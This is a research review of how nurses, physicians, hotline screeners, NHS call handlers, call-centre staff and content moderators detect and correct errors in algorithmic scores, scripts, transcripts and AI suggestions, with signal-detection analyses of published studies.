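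The errors in this experiment were fairly easy to catch for someone who knew the field. The reports described the findings in words, so residents did not have to interpret an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points. Dratsch's radiologists had to read the mammograms themselves, which may be why experience protected them less. All the advanced residents had also completed a placement in breast radiology, so the study cannot separate the effect of years of training from that of practice at this task.

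*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* also found that experience helped with both kinds of mistake. It compared medical students and primary care physicians diagnosing ear infections. On its index of automation bias, a value above 1 means the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, and the index fell steadily to 0.9 among physicians with at least 11 years of experience. A second index, for keeping a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, fell from 1.1 to 0.68.

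A study of autism diagnosis seems to show the largest effect of experience, but its sample is very small. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees, none with any formal education in AI, to decide whether children in four real case histories needed an autism evaluation. For two of the four, software underlined sentences that matched diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. Participants were right in 62.5% of cases when the suggestion was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, and their confidence was high either way.

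Trainees scored 68.75% when the suggestions were right and 0% when they were wrong. Clinicians who had finished their training scored 56.25% with right suggestions and 66.67% with wrong ones. Leroy and colleagues report that this difference in pattern is statistically significant. They interpret it as over-reliance by trainees and scepticism among experienced clinicians that could become excessive.

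But the 0% is based on four decisions and the 66.67% on six. With none right out of four, the trainees' true rate could be anything up to about 60%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the two groups. The evidence that experienced clinicians were too sceptical is weaker still, because it compares 9 right decisions out of 16 with 4 out of 6. Only two cases had wrong suggestions, and in one the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence saying that the child had autism. Of the six participants who saw the software's wrong suggestion for that child, four still made the wrong decision.

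Leroy and colleagues recommend training clinicians in AI literacy, but nobody in their study had received any. Their data fit better with the idea that clinical knowledge helps, though the evidence for that comes from only ten decisions with wrong advice.

### Nurses and nursing students

Nurses resemble the workers this report is about more closely than physicians do, because many nurses act on alerts and scores without the authority to diagnose. Only two research groups have run experiments that gave nurses or nursing students predictions the researchers knew to be wrong. Both used simulations, and neither tested the effect of teaching people about AI.

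In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues in Germany asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians whether photographs of wounds showed maceration, which is skin softened by moisture at the wound's edge. Participants judged six images without help, then six with an AI's recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and the researchers had not warned participants that the AI could make mistakes.

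Nurses agreed with 39.4% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with 37.5%. The gap was larger between people with certified training in wound care, who agreed with 29.1%, and those without it, who agreed with 45.8%. After adjustment for other differences, including how well people did on the first six images, certified training was still associated with 12.5 percentage points less agreement.

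Maceration is either present or absent, so a person guessing at random would agree with half of the wrong recommendations. Participants without the certificate did only slightly better than chance. The study did not report how often people rejected correct recommendations, so the certified staff may have been better at spotting errors or just more likely to disagree with any recommendation.

In a later paper, *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same task, covering both right and wrong recommendations. Relevant qualifications were associated with 1.4 times the odds of a correct decision, equivalent to a rise in accuracy from 50% to about 58%. Because the analysis included right recommendations, this suggests somewhat better judgement, not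 just more suspicion of the AI. However, the participants in the two papers probably overlap, and people who seek certificates may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

Whether the advice was correct affected decisions much more than anything about the person receiving it. The odds of a correct decision were 10 times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one. Someone who was right 45% of the time with wrong recommendations would be right about 89% of the time with correct ones. Neither trust in AI nor being a nurse rather than a physician had a significant effect.

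The American study is larger but provides little evidence about working nurses. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes how Dane Morey and colleagues tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern for each from 0 to 10. Every case included vital signs and laboratory results, and some also included an AI's prediction of the chance of an emergency, notes marking relevant data, or both.

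More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. The most misleading ones reduced it by more than 100%, which presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about those heading for an emergency. Data contradicting the prediction were on the same screen, but notes pointing to them did little to prevent this. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said it "swept everything else away". According to the university's account, brief training in the technology is not enough to make such systems safe, but the experiment did not compare trained people with untrained ones.

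*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) estimates how accurate an AI would have to be for nurses to use it safely. Because data on nurses are scarce, Tajima had to model their reliance on advice using three experiments in which online workers predicted whether people on speed dates would want to meet again. Tajima describes the resulting threshold, 89% accuracy for novices doing complex tasks, as an illustration and not a standard for hospitals. Evidence from real work is also scarce. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports on AI systems that act with some independence, and only two evaluated nurses using them in live work. None of the experiments described here enrolled community health workers, who often have less clinical training than nurses and fewer colleagues to ask.

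Intensive care nurses interviewed for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* described checking as routine. One said she would verify the number on the monitor and then reassess the patient before acting on it. Most of the nurses had rarely or never used AI for such problems, so they were mainly describing what they expected to do. The simulations, however, did not let participants reassess a patient in person. A participant looking at a photograph of a wound could not touch the skin, and Ohio State's students had no patient to examine. A nurse doing triage by telephone cannot examine the patient either.

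## How do call-centre workers notice wrong scores, scripts and transcripts?

Call-centre workers can listen to the caller, ask more questions and sometimes look up records, which gives them information their software lacks. Staff on a child-protection hotline, NHS telephone lines and a power company's enquiry line all used such information to correct outputs that looked wrong to them. The best evidence on whether they were right comes from the child-protection hotline, where researchers could work out afterwards which outputs had been wrong.

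### A tool that displayed the wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool on its child-protection hotline. When someone such as a teacher or relative calls with a concern, a call screener looks up the family's records and recommends whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool adds a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records about the people named in the report, including earlier contact with child welfare services, criminal history and behavioural health.

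*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that one model predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and another predicts whether someone will report the child again. The tool converts each prediction into a score and shows the highest score for any child in the report. This score does not estimate whether the allegation is true. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but staff can still decide not to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

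Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been wrongly returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so a family with a long history could be scored as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from the correct records, which let them see what staff did when the displayed score differed from the correct one. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

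The analysis covers 11,802 reports through December 2017. It leaves out reports that staff had no choice about, such as those of sexual abuse, which the county must investigate.

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label that should not have appeared | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, lower than it should have been | almost 60% |
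| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | about 30% |

Staff followed 66% of all "mandatory" labels and 57% of the wrong ones. The 66% includes the wrong labels, so staff must have followed a somewhat higher share of the correct ones. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, for example, staff followed about 68% of the correct ones, and d', the measure of how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, would be only about 0.3. This probably understates their judgement, because the county did not expect staff to follow the score every time, and staff may have had good reasons for not investigating some correctly labelled cases.

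Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated those with an understated score about twice as often as the others. They seem to have been right, because after visiting the families, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

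When scores were overstated, however, staff investigated about as often as when scores were correct, at least below the highest range. They may have been readier to add an investigation than to drop one, since leaving a child in danger is worse than making an unnecessary visit.

### Did the screeners detect the errors?

The results show that staff often made good decisions despite a wrong score, but not that they noticed the score was wrong. Suppose the tool counts a family's five earlier reports as zero and displays a score of 8 instead of 17. The screener reads about the five reports, hears a worrying account from the caller and recommends an investigation, as she might have done without seeing the score.

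Staff took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a "mandatory" label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They still investigated about 45% of all reports, so they had changed which families they chose. Part of this change may have happened because they needed extra approval to reject a "mandatory" label.

Among the cases that should have had a "mandatory" label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score had caused the rise to 71%, staff should have investigated closer to 58% of these badly underscored cases. They may have investigated more because the glitch replaced real history with zeros, so the families with the most understated scores probably had the most history for a screener to find.

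The recalculated scores are also imperfect because they may reflect details that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. An investigation can uncover such details, so a case's recalculated score might be higher because staff investigated it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the glitch did.

Staff could correct for the glitch because they still had the call and the county's records, which contained the correct history even when the model received zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two other reasons for the good results. Staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records. The tool also did not explain its scores. A list of inputs might have revealed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers could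 not test any of these explanations because every screener worked under the same conditions.

Staff could make the right decision in case after case without discovering the fault behind the bad scores. An employer needs them to catch both the individual errors and the fault. A screener who overrules a bad score protects one family, but the tool will keep producing bad scores until someone recognises the pattern and reports it.

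### What the screeners knew about the tool

Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline when the tool had been in use for nearly five years. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. The staff remembered brief training, years earlier, on how to run the tool and view the score. Few recalled being told which factors the model used or how much each counted, and one screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had published detailed documents about the tool online, but it deliberately told staff little about the model, fearing they would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted.

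The screeners taught themselves how the tool scored families. Before running it, they read a family's history and guessed the score. Some left one family member out, ran the tool, then added that person and ran it again to see how the score changed. Screeners also discussed surprising scores across their open-plan office, although the official procedure assigned only one screener and one supervisor to each case.

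These methods taught them a good deal, but some of what they learned was wrong.

| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports about a family raise the score | They did raise it |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people in a report means a higher score | More parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
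| A history of public welfare raises the score | The model had stopped using welfare records in November 2018 |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (held by some) | The model had used broad allegation types since 2018 |

The correct beliefs were useful when screeners also knew something about the family. For example, parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. Screeners knew that repeated reports raised the score, and they could tell from the calls that the parents were retaliating, so they had a specific reason to doubt a high score. They had worked out the effect of repeated reports for themselves, which is the kind of system-specific knowledge the training experiments tried to teach.

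A mistaken belief could do the opposite. Having more children lowered the score, so something else must have made a large family's score high. A screener who thinks that having many children raises the score may dismiss that high score as an effect of the family's size.

Screeners could often notice a wrong score from what they knew about the family. One saw a high score that seemed to come mainly from the father's record, but she knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. The staff found no other sign of immediate danger and overrode the score. In another case the score was low, but the caller described worrying details about a relative visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

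These examples support the earlier suggestion that staff corrected wrong scores by checking them against information the model lacked, but they don't show how often this worked. Kawakami and colleagues watched screeners take 32 calls, only 7 of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and watched supervisors make 14 decisions. The researchers had no independent way to tell which of those scores were wrong.

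Staff also judged the tool's scores against something it wasn't predicting. The tool predicted events over the next two years, whereas staff mostly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. One supervisor said it was easy to spot a score that looked wrong, such as when a teenager had missed school and the tool gave a high score because of the family's history. But that score could have been an accurate forecast. The supervisor had a good reason not to treat truancy as an emergency, but that didn't show that the prediction was wrong.

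### Pressure to agree

Screeners and supervisors sometimes accepted scores they disagreed with. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode "mandatory" labels. Staff knew of no official limit on overrides, but they sensed that they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One supervisor described helping screeners decide whether they had to follow a high score, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

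Overriding a score also took more work, because staff had to write an explanation. The tool's designers had intended this to prompt reflection and provide feedback, but staff found it tedious. Many of their comments received no reply, and the replies that came tended to explain why the score had been right. Some staff stopped sending feedback. Staff also believed that they now disagreed with the tool less often than before, and talked about its mistakes less.

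The pressure could affect people who thought they were not influenced by it. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one after she saw a high score. She said she had to, although the score was not high enough for a "mandatory" label.

Better knowledge of the model would not have removed this pressure, but several staff thought it would help them judge when to trust the score. They most wanted to know which factors had influenced the score in a given case. They had particular trouble with scores of about 10 to 14, which they generally disregarded because they could learn so little from a middling number with no explanation.

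The two Allegheny studies are the strongest field evidence that people can correct for an algorithm's errors without technical training. The decisions affected real families, nobody had planted the errors, and the researchers knew what the scores should have been. If later interviews also reflect the earlier period, the staff who dealt with the errors had been told little about the model. They did have the caller's account, the family's records and their own experience of child protection.

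The studies do not show that technical training would have been useless, because no group of screeners had received it and could serve as a comparison. A short explanation of the inputs might have helped staff discover the false zeros or distrust more of the overstated scores. The studies also do not show how well staff dealt with scores that were calculated correctly but predicted badly, because the recalculated score is itself only the model's estimate.

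It is also unclear whether newer staff would do as well. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. Staff who have always started from a score may get less practice at forming a view from the records alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that such staff may need training in using the other sources of information. That would be training in the work more than in AI.

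### Results that do not fit the caller

NHS call handlers have no family records to compare with a score. They also help to produce the output, because the answers they enter determine which questions NHS Pathways shows. A handler can therefore cause a wrong result by misunderstanding a caller, or prevent one by checking an answer.

Two research projects from the University of Southampton show how handlers do this. *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (Pope, Halford and colleagues, 2013) reports on nearly 500 hours of observation at an ambulance service, a new urgent-care line and an out-of-hours doctors' service. Turnbull (2014) reports on a further 356 hours at five NHS 111 sites in 2011 and 2012. The developers have updated the software since then, so the studies are a better guide to how people handle such a system than to its current rules.

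Handlers at the ambulance service had 12 days of training on the software, and NHS 111 handlers had to pass a two-week course before taking calls. The ambulance service also found it useful to teach some medicine, such as what happens during a stroke, so that handlers would understand the symptoms they were asking about.

Handlers often caught a potential error before the software reached a result. One question is whether a child is "floppy and lifeless", and a yes leads to an ambulance. A handler told Turnbull's team that some parents say yes when their child is only sleepy and listless, so she would keep talking and ask, for instance, whether the child was like a rag doll. Handlers also learned that almost everyone says yes when asked about a "ripping or tearing" pain, so they found other ways to ask.

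The handlers knew how one tool fails. They had learned from taking calls which questions drew misleading answers, and they had an easy way to check. New handlers, who lacked this practice, often sent ambulances at a high rate.

At other times, the result itself seemed wrong. One handler was assessing a child's eye problem, which the mother thought might be hay fever, when the software recommended seeing an optician within three days. It was the second time the handler had seen that result, and it "didn't feel appropriate". The handler passed the call to a paramedic in the same room. The field notes don't show whether the optician would have been the right choice.

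Callers can also alert handlers to a possible wrong result. Some described their symptoms so strongly that the software recommended an ambulance, then protested that they were not that ill, which gave the handler a reason to recheck the answers. But callers may also protest because they are frightened of hospital or do not understand how serious their symptoms are, so a protest is weak evidence that the software was wrong.

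Handlers had little time to do any of this. *Using the concept of hubots to understand the work*, a paper from the same research group, describes an emergency call (hubots are robots in a Swedish television drama). The handler clicks on a map of the body, works through questions about the chest, matches the caller's replies to the options on the screen and types notes for the crew while the caller is still talking. The ambulance is already on its way, and she is trying to finish before it arrives.

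Experience made handlers faster but could make them less careful. One handler who sped through his calls said this was probably a bad habit, and that he might sometimes miss something because he knew the questions so well.

### How far may a handler depart from the script?

Handlers could rephrase a question as long as they kept its clinical meaning. They could not make a result less urgent themselves, but they could ask a clinician to do so. At one site, a handler who had a hunch that the patient was worse than the answers suggested could also ask a supervisor to make the result more urgent.

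In practice, handlers could get around some of these limits. They sometimes repeated a question or restarted the assessment when it was heading for an ambulance that they thought unnecessary. Others steered the assessment to make sure that an ambulance went. One handler said that you could ask questions "in such a way as to change the response".

This flexibility can correct a misunderstanding, but it can also remove a true warning. If a caller says yes to a question about crushing chest pain and the handler believes it is indigestion, the handler may ask again in a milder way and get a no. The software will then give a less urgent result, and the record will show that the handler followed it. A researcher who counted only overrides would miss both good and bad corrections.

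The auditors who reviewed calls allowed handlers some discretion. Pope and colleagues describe an ambulance call handler who sent a crew to an anxious elderly woman although the software had not recommended one. The woman had trouble hearing and speaking and had already talked to two services. Passing her to a third would have caused more delay and distress. The handler called her own decision "naughty" and defended it by saying that she had not overridden the software recently. She overrode it this time because she thought following it would treat the caller badly, not because she had found a medical error in its result.

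Habit and local expectations led to other departures. At the out-of-hours service, callers had always been able to speak to a doctor, and handlers often left the assessment early to book them an appointment. Turnbull found the same thing at a 111 site that had previously run an out-of-hours service. When the result was that callers should see their own doctor within three days, several handlers there routinely passed them to a nurse instead. Their manager was surprised by how many did this. These handlers were rejecting a whole type of result, so they would have rejected correct results along with wrong ones.

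### Passing the call to a clinician

Handlers could end an assessment early and transfer the caller to a clinical adviser, usually a nurse or paramedic. They did this when the patient had a complicated history or several symptoms at once, or when the caller was not with the patient or had answered "not sure" to at least three questions. These signs are easier to recognise than a wrong result, because the handler does not need to know what the right result would be. Pope and colleagues report that the developers first tried and failed to build such complex cases into the software. The ambulance service then brought in clinical supervisors to deal with them.

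Handlers asked for help more often at some sites than at others. At one small call centre, clinicians sat close by, listened in on calls and checked every result that meant sending an ambulance. At another, the clinical advisers worked for a different organisation in a different building, and handlers tended to ask each other or a non-clinical supervisor. Two sites trained handlers to take each call as far as they could before seeking help. At the fifth site, handlers transferred so many calls that a clinical adviser complained.

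Some of this was a way of passing on responsibility. *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017), a later article on the same fieldwork, describes handlers as interpreting risk and passing part of it to clinicians and part to callers. A handler might ask the caller what they would like to do when an ambulance seemed unnecessary, but would be more forceful when one seemed necessary.

The clinicians were supposed to check the handler's assessment and continue from there, but many preferred to start again. One nurse compared taking over in the middle to starting a book halfway through. In Turnbull's survey, 70% of non-clinical staff agreed that handlers without clinical training could safely assess calls with NHS Pathways, compared with 27% of clinical staff.

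### Are clinicians better at it?

Sexton (2025) compared two stages of assessment in 98,946 calls to NHS 111 in north-west England. In each, a handler using NHS Pathways assessed the patient first, and a clinician, typically a nurse, then reassessed them with different software. Hospital records showed which patients went to an emergency department or were admitted to hospital within 24 hours of the second assessment.

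The table treats a rating of "care within two hours" as an alarm. H is the share of patients with an emergency department visit or admission whose call received that rating. F is the same share among all other patients. H, F and d' are calculated from the published counts.

| | Handlers with NHS Pathways | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Calls rated as needing care within two hours | 70,428 | 19,984 |
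| Went to an emergency department, of those calls | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| H for emergency visits | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| F for emergency visits | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| d' for emergency visits | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| Admitted to hospital, of those calls | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| H for admissions | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| F for admissions | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| d' for admissions | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The clinicians raised far fewer alarms and were better at telling which patients would end up in hospital. But the comparison favours them in three ways. First, they spoke to the patient last, so their advice influenced who went to an emergency department. Admission depends more on the hospital's own assessment, and the clinicians' advantage in predicting it is only about half as large. Second, they could see what the handler had recorded. Third, the data include only calls that reached a clinician, which leaves out callers whom NHS Pathways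 sent straight to emergency care or advised to look after themselves. Those callers probably included many of the easiest cases to tell apart.

Passing a call to a clinician prevents many unnecessary urgent ratings, but the clinicians' higher threshold can also remove justified ones. Emergency departments judged 3,003 of the patients to need immediate or very urgent care. The first assessment had rated 52.5% of them as needing care within an hour, compared with 23.2% at the second.

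It also matters which clinician takes the call. About 1.5% of all the patients were admitted to hospital after the clinician rated them as needing same-day care or less. After allowing for differences between patients and calls, the odds of this outcome were about 16 times as high for clinicians near the top of the range as for those near the bottom. The odds were also higher for calls between midnight and 6am and for the shortest calls. A patient who is admitted the next morning may have got worse overnight, so not every such case was a mistake.

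Sexton's figures measure the handler and the software together, so they cannot show whether handlers improved on NHS Pathways by probing and re-asking, or made its results worse. To find out, a researcher could play recorded calls to clinicians, have them enter the answers they think the caller gave, and compare the results with those the original handler reached.

### Transcripts and pre-filled forms

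Staff who answer customers' questions have a simpler way to spot errors, because the output is often a record of what the caller has just said. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. The assistant transcribed calls live, drafted entries for the forms staff filled in and labelled customers' emotions.

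When transcribing calls, the assistant confused words that sound alike, often failed with strong accents or Cantonese, and broke phone numbers into pieces that staff had to re-enter by hand. It sometimes missed the beginning of a call, and in calls of more than half an hour it might stop after the first 10 or 15 minutes. Staff knew these patterns from using the assistant, and they could see most of them on the screen or hear them in the call.

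Checking the forms took more judgement. The assistant wrote long descriptions in everyday language, but the company wanted short entries in its own standard terms. It also filled in the customer's address and, from that, the local power supply unit, which determined who would receive the job, so a slightly wrong address could send the work to the wrong place. One team leader said there would be "many errors" if staff accepted these suggestions without checking them.

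The same team leader said that when an entry needed only one or two sentences, cutting down the assistant's draft could take longer than writing from scratch. But other workers valued the transcripts because they saved typing and remembering, especially when a customer talked fast or gave a long address. These are impressions, as Qin and colleagues did not time the work. They also did not measure how often the assistant was wrong or how many of its errors staff missed.

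A call centre could measure all of this from its own recordings. An auditor could listen to a random sample of calls and compare what the customer said with the assistant's draft and the finished form. The share of wrong entries that staff corrected would be the hit rate, and the share of right entries that they changed to something wrong would be close to a false alarm rate. The centre could also switch off pre-filling for a random set of calls and compare how long the forms take. Staff can make mistakes when they type the entries themselves, so the auditor should count the errors in both sets of forms.

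Most workers ignored the assistant's emotion labels. It seemed to base them on volume and labelled normal speech as a bad attitude, and the workers said they could easily hear how a customer felt. Ignoring every label avoids the false ones, and these workers probably lost little by doing so, because they could judge mood better by listening.

The transcripts were most useful when staff had missed or forgotten something, but that was also when they were hardest to check. One worker scrolled back through the transcript when he could not remember a customer's address. If the assistant had transcribed it wrongly, he might not have known unless the address failed to match the company's records or he asked the customer to repeat it. On another occasion, his headset broke and he could not hear the customer, who could still hear him. He continued the call by reading the transcript and replying aloud,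 but he had no way to hear whether it matched what the customer said.

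## How well do people judge content when a machine has already judged it?

Content moderators usually have to judge a post from what is on the screen, often next to a machine's verdict, and can't ask for more information as a call handler can. Most of the evidence comes from paid online raters, and it suggests that people correct fewer of a model's errors when they have its help. The few studies of employed moderators are small, and their results are less worrying.

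### How a post reaches a moderator

A platform typically runs posts through a classifier, which scores how likely each one is to break a rule. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) explains that platforms immediately remove posts the system flags with high confidence. Trained reviewers judge the other flagged posts, along with posts that users report and appeals against removals. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on moderation, notes that a platform may delete a post automatically once enough users have flagged it, or may send it to a moderator. The employer may later audit a sample of the moderators' decisions.

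Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 break its rules, and the classifier sorts them as follows.

| | Posts | Posts that break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 60 | 55 |
| Sent to a moderator | 200 | 80 |
| Left up without review | 9,740 | 65 |

A moderator who judged every post in the queue correctly would remove 80 bad posts and clear 120 harmless ones. The platform would still miss 65 of the 200 bad posts, because no moderator would see them unless a user reported them. Five harmless posts would also stay down unless their owners appealed. Knowing that classifiers tend to miss coded insults would not help the moderator, because the posts with those insults are not in the queue.

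An audit of the moderator's decisions would find no errors and would not reveal the missed posts. To find them, the employer would have to sample the 9,740 posts that nobody reviewed. Only about 1 in 150 of those breaks a rule, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about seven violations.

A similar problem arose at Gram Vaani, an Indian social enterprise whose forums let people record and hear messages by telephone. Khullar, Burnwal and colleagues built software for it that rejects blank recordings before moderators hear them, and describe the work in *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation* (2021). In a test, the software wrongly marked 33 of 2,882 publishable recordings as blank. Moderators liked having a shorter queue and said it made them less anxious, but they could not correct a wrongful rejection because the recording never reached them.

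### When the machine's answer is on the screen

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements of 3,957 items from 416 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. The items included factual questions, questions about bias, and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people worked unaided, and others had one of two forms of help.

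The first form of help was a shortlist of up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, and raters could not see which one the model favoured. The second form divided the question into subtasks. Google's Gemini completed the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the raters, who could also edit its answers. Gemini then either divided the unsolved subtasks further or drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

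For each item, the researchers compared the most common answer among three raters with the answer the model gave on its own. In the table, F, d' (skill at telling wrong outputs from right ones) and c (the evidence needed to reject an output) are calculated from the published figures. Unaided raters appear twice because each form of help used a different model.

| | Unaided, against Sonnet | Shortlist from Sonnet | Unaided, against Gemini | Subtasks with Gemini |
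|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's errors corrected (H) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Model's right answers missed (F) | 23.7% | 16.4% | 22.4% | 10.9% |
| d' | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Raters' overall accuracy changed little with the shortlist because gains on some items nearly cancelled out losses on others. Raters with the shortlist did 7.3 percentage points better on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which added about 4.8 points to their overall score. They did 16.1 points worse on the items that Sonnet got wrong, which subtracted about 5.6 points.

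Raters with either form of help were less ready to overrule the model's answer. Those with subtasks told its right answers from its wrong ones about as well as unaided raters did, so they seem mainly to have agreed with it more. Those with the shortlist also seem to have been worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. These values are rough because some items had more than two possible answers, and a rater who replaced the model's wrong answer with another wrong one does not count as having corrected it.

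The shortlist often included the right answer, but this did not help raters much. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right. Only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right answer on items about AI lying, and 16% did on items about which of two replies a person had preferred. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time.

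Seeing the right answer on the screen is of little use to people who can't recognise it independently. Raters could not have been deferring to the model's ranking, because it was hidden from them. Sonnet may have written more persuasive reasons for its favourite, or whatever misled the model may also have misled people. The study tested neither explanation.

Raters also had less to do on the subtasks than planned. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none blank. Most raters therefore reviewed its answers instead of supplying missing ones.

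Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational. They collected the unaided and assisted judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements of the agents' plans, compared with 43 who worked with subtasks. Unaided raters correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for raters with the shortlist and 84.9% for those with subtasks, but a few unusually careful people among the 11 could explain that difference.

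The comparison models could also search the web on the factual and cultural questions, while the assistants could not. Accuracy on the 300 factual questions was 26.3 points lower with the shortlist than without help. That alone lowered the shortlist's overall score by about two points, so without those questions it would have been slightly higher than the score without help.

Rating also differs from moderating. The researchers chose tasks that models often got wrong, so moderators may see far fewer errors than the raters did. Moderators often decide alone, while the study used three raters' votes to decide each answer. They also apply a written policy that they may know well, and their mistakes can silence someone or leave abuse online. The 36.7% and 20.6% are therefore poor estimates of how many errors moderators catch, though moderators could still show the same increase in agreement.

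Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used material closer to what moderators review in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*. They asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German criminal law each one broke. One group worked without AI help, another saw a single law suggested by AI with a reason, and a third saw AI-generated arguments for and against several laws. For both groups with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

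When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The advantage was clearest when the law the AI chose was close to the right one or too broad. A single suggestion sped up decisions when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons people gave in their reports and sometimes made those reasons worse.

Sonnet's shortlist gave a reason for each answer but was not designed to argue against any of them, which may be why it helped less. However, the two studies used different tasks, and the people reporting posts were ordinary users, whose reports a moderator would still have to judge.

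### Do professional moderators defer to the machine?

Calabrese and colleagues say that little published research involves real moderators. Of the experiments covered here, only theirs tested employed moderators with planted errors. They recruited 25 moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires, and asked each to judge 2,400 posts from a research dataset on hate speech.

Each moderator judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the words that identified the target and the abuse. About 10% of the posts in each set broke no rule. Another 10% broke a rule but, in the two sets with explanations, came with a wrong one. The tags cut the average time per post by 1.34 seconds, from 18.14, while the policy rule made no difference to speed. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on the posts with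 planted errors.

One reason may be that these moderators could judge most posts without help, just as the Allegheny hotline staff could reach their own view without the machine's. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they ignored it. They used the tags more, but some moderators noticed that some tags were wrong and complained.

Accuracy is a weak measure in this study because a moderator who removed every post would have scored about 90%. Without explanations, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The answer key came from crowdworkers, while platforms usually treat professional moderators' decisions as correct, so some apparent mistakes may have been errors in the key. The study did not measure what the moderators knew about AI.

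*Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) states that human moderators tend to rely too much on algorithms, and calls this the "algorithmic compliance effect". The source it cites, a 2023 article by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions, does not support the claim. Participants in that article's experiments saw predictions of teachers' performance that other evidence contradicted. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias when they compared an algorithm's predictions with a human expert's. In the second experiment, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance for teachers from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

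Li and colleagues recruited 50 people, mostly long-standing users of Chinese review platforms, to judge disputes between customers and merchants. The researchers wrote advice based on earlier verdicts and showed it to some participants, attributing it to AI. The advice weakened or removed five biases in favour of the more powerful party, but strengthened one and introduced another. Because the researchers set out to write good advice, the experiment cannot show how often people accept bad advice. Li and colleagues also suggest that technical literacy affects how much moderators trust AI, but they did not measure it.

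At Gram Vaani, 13 employed moderators tested the new software, which also transcribed recordings, in a field study. They still had to listen to each message, so they could compare the transcript with what they heard. When they wrote a full transcript, about 30% of the time they did not use the machine's version at all because it was so poor. They found the transcripts useful if no more than 10% to 15% of the words were wrong. They also wanted confidence scores to show which outputs to check more carefully. Khullar and colleagues measured the time saved but not how many errors the moderators missed.

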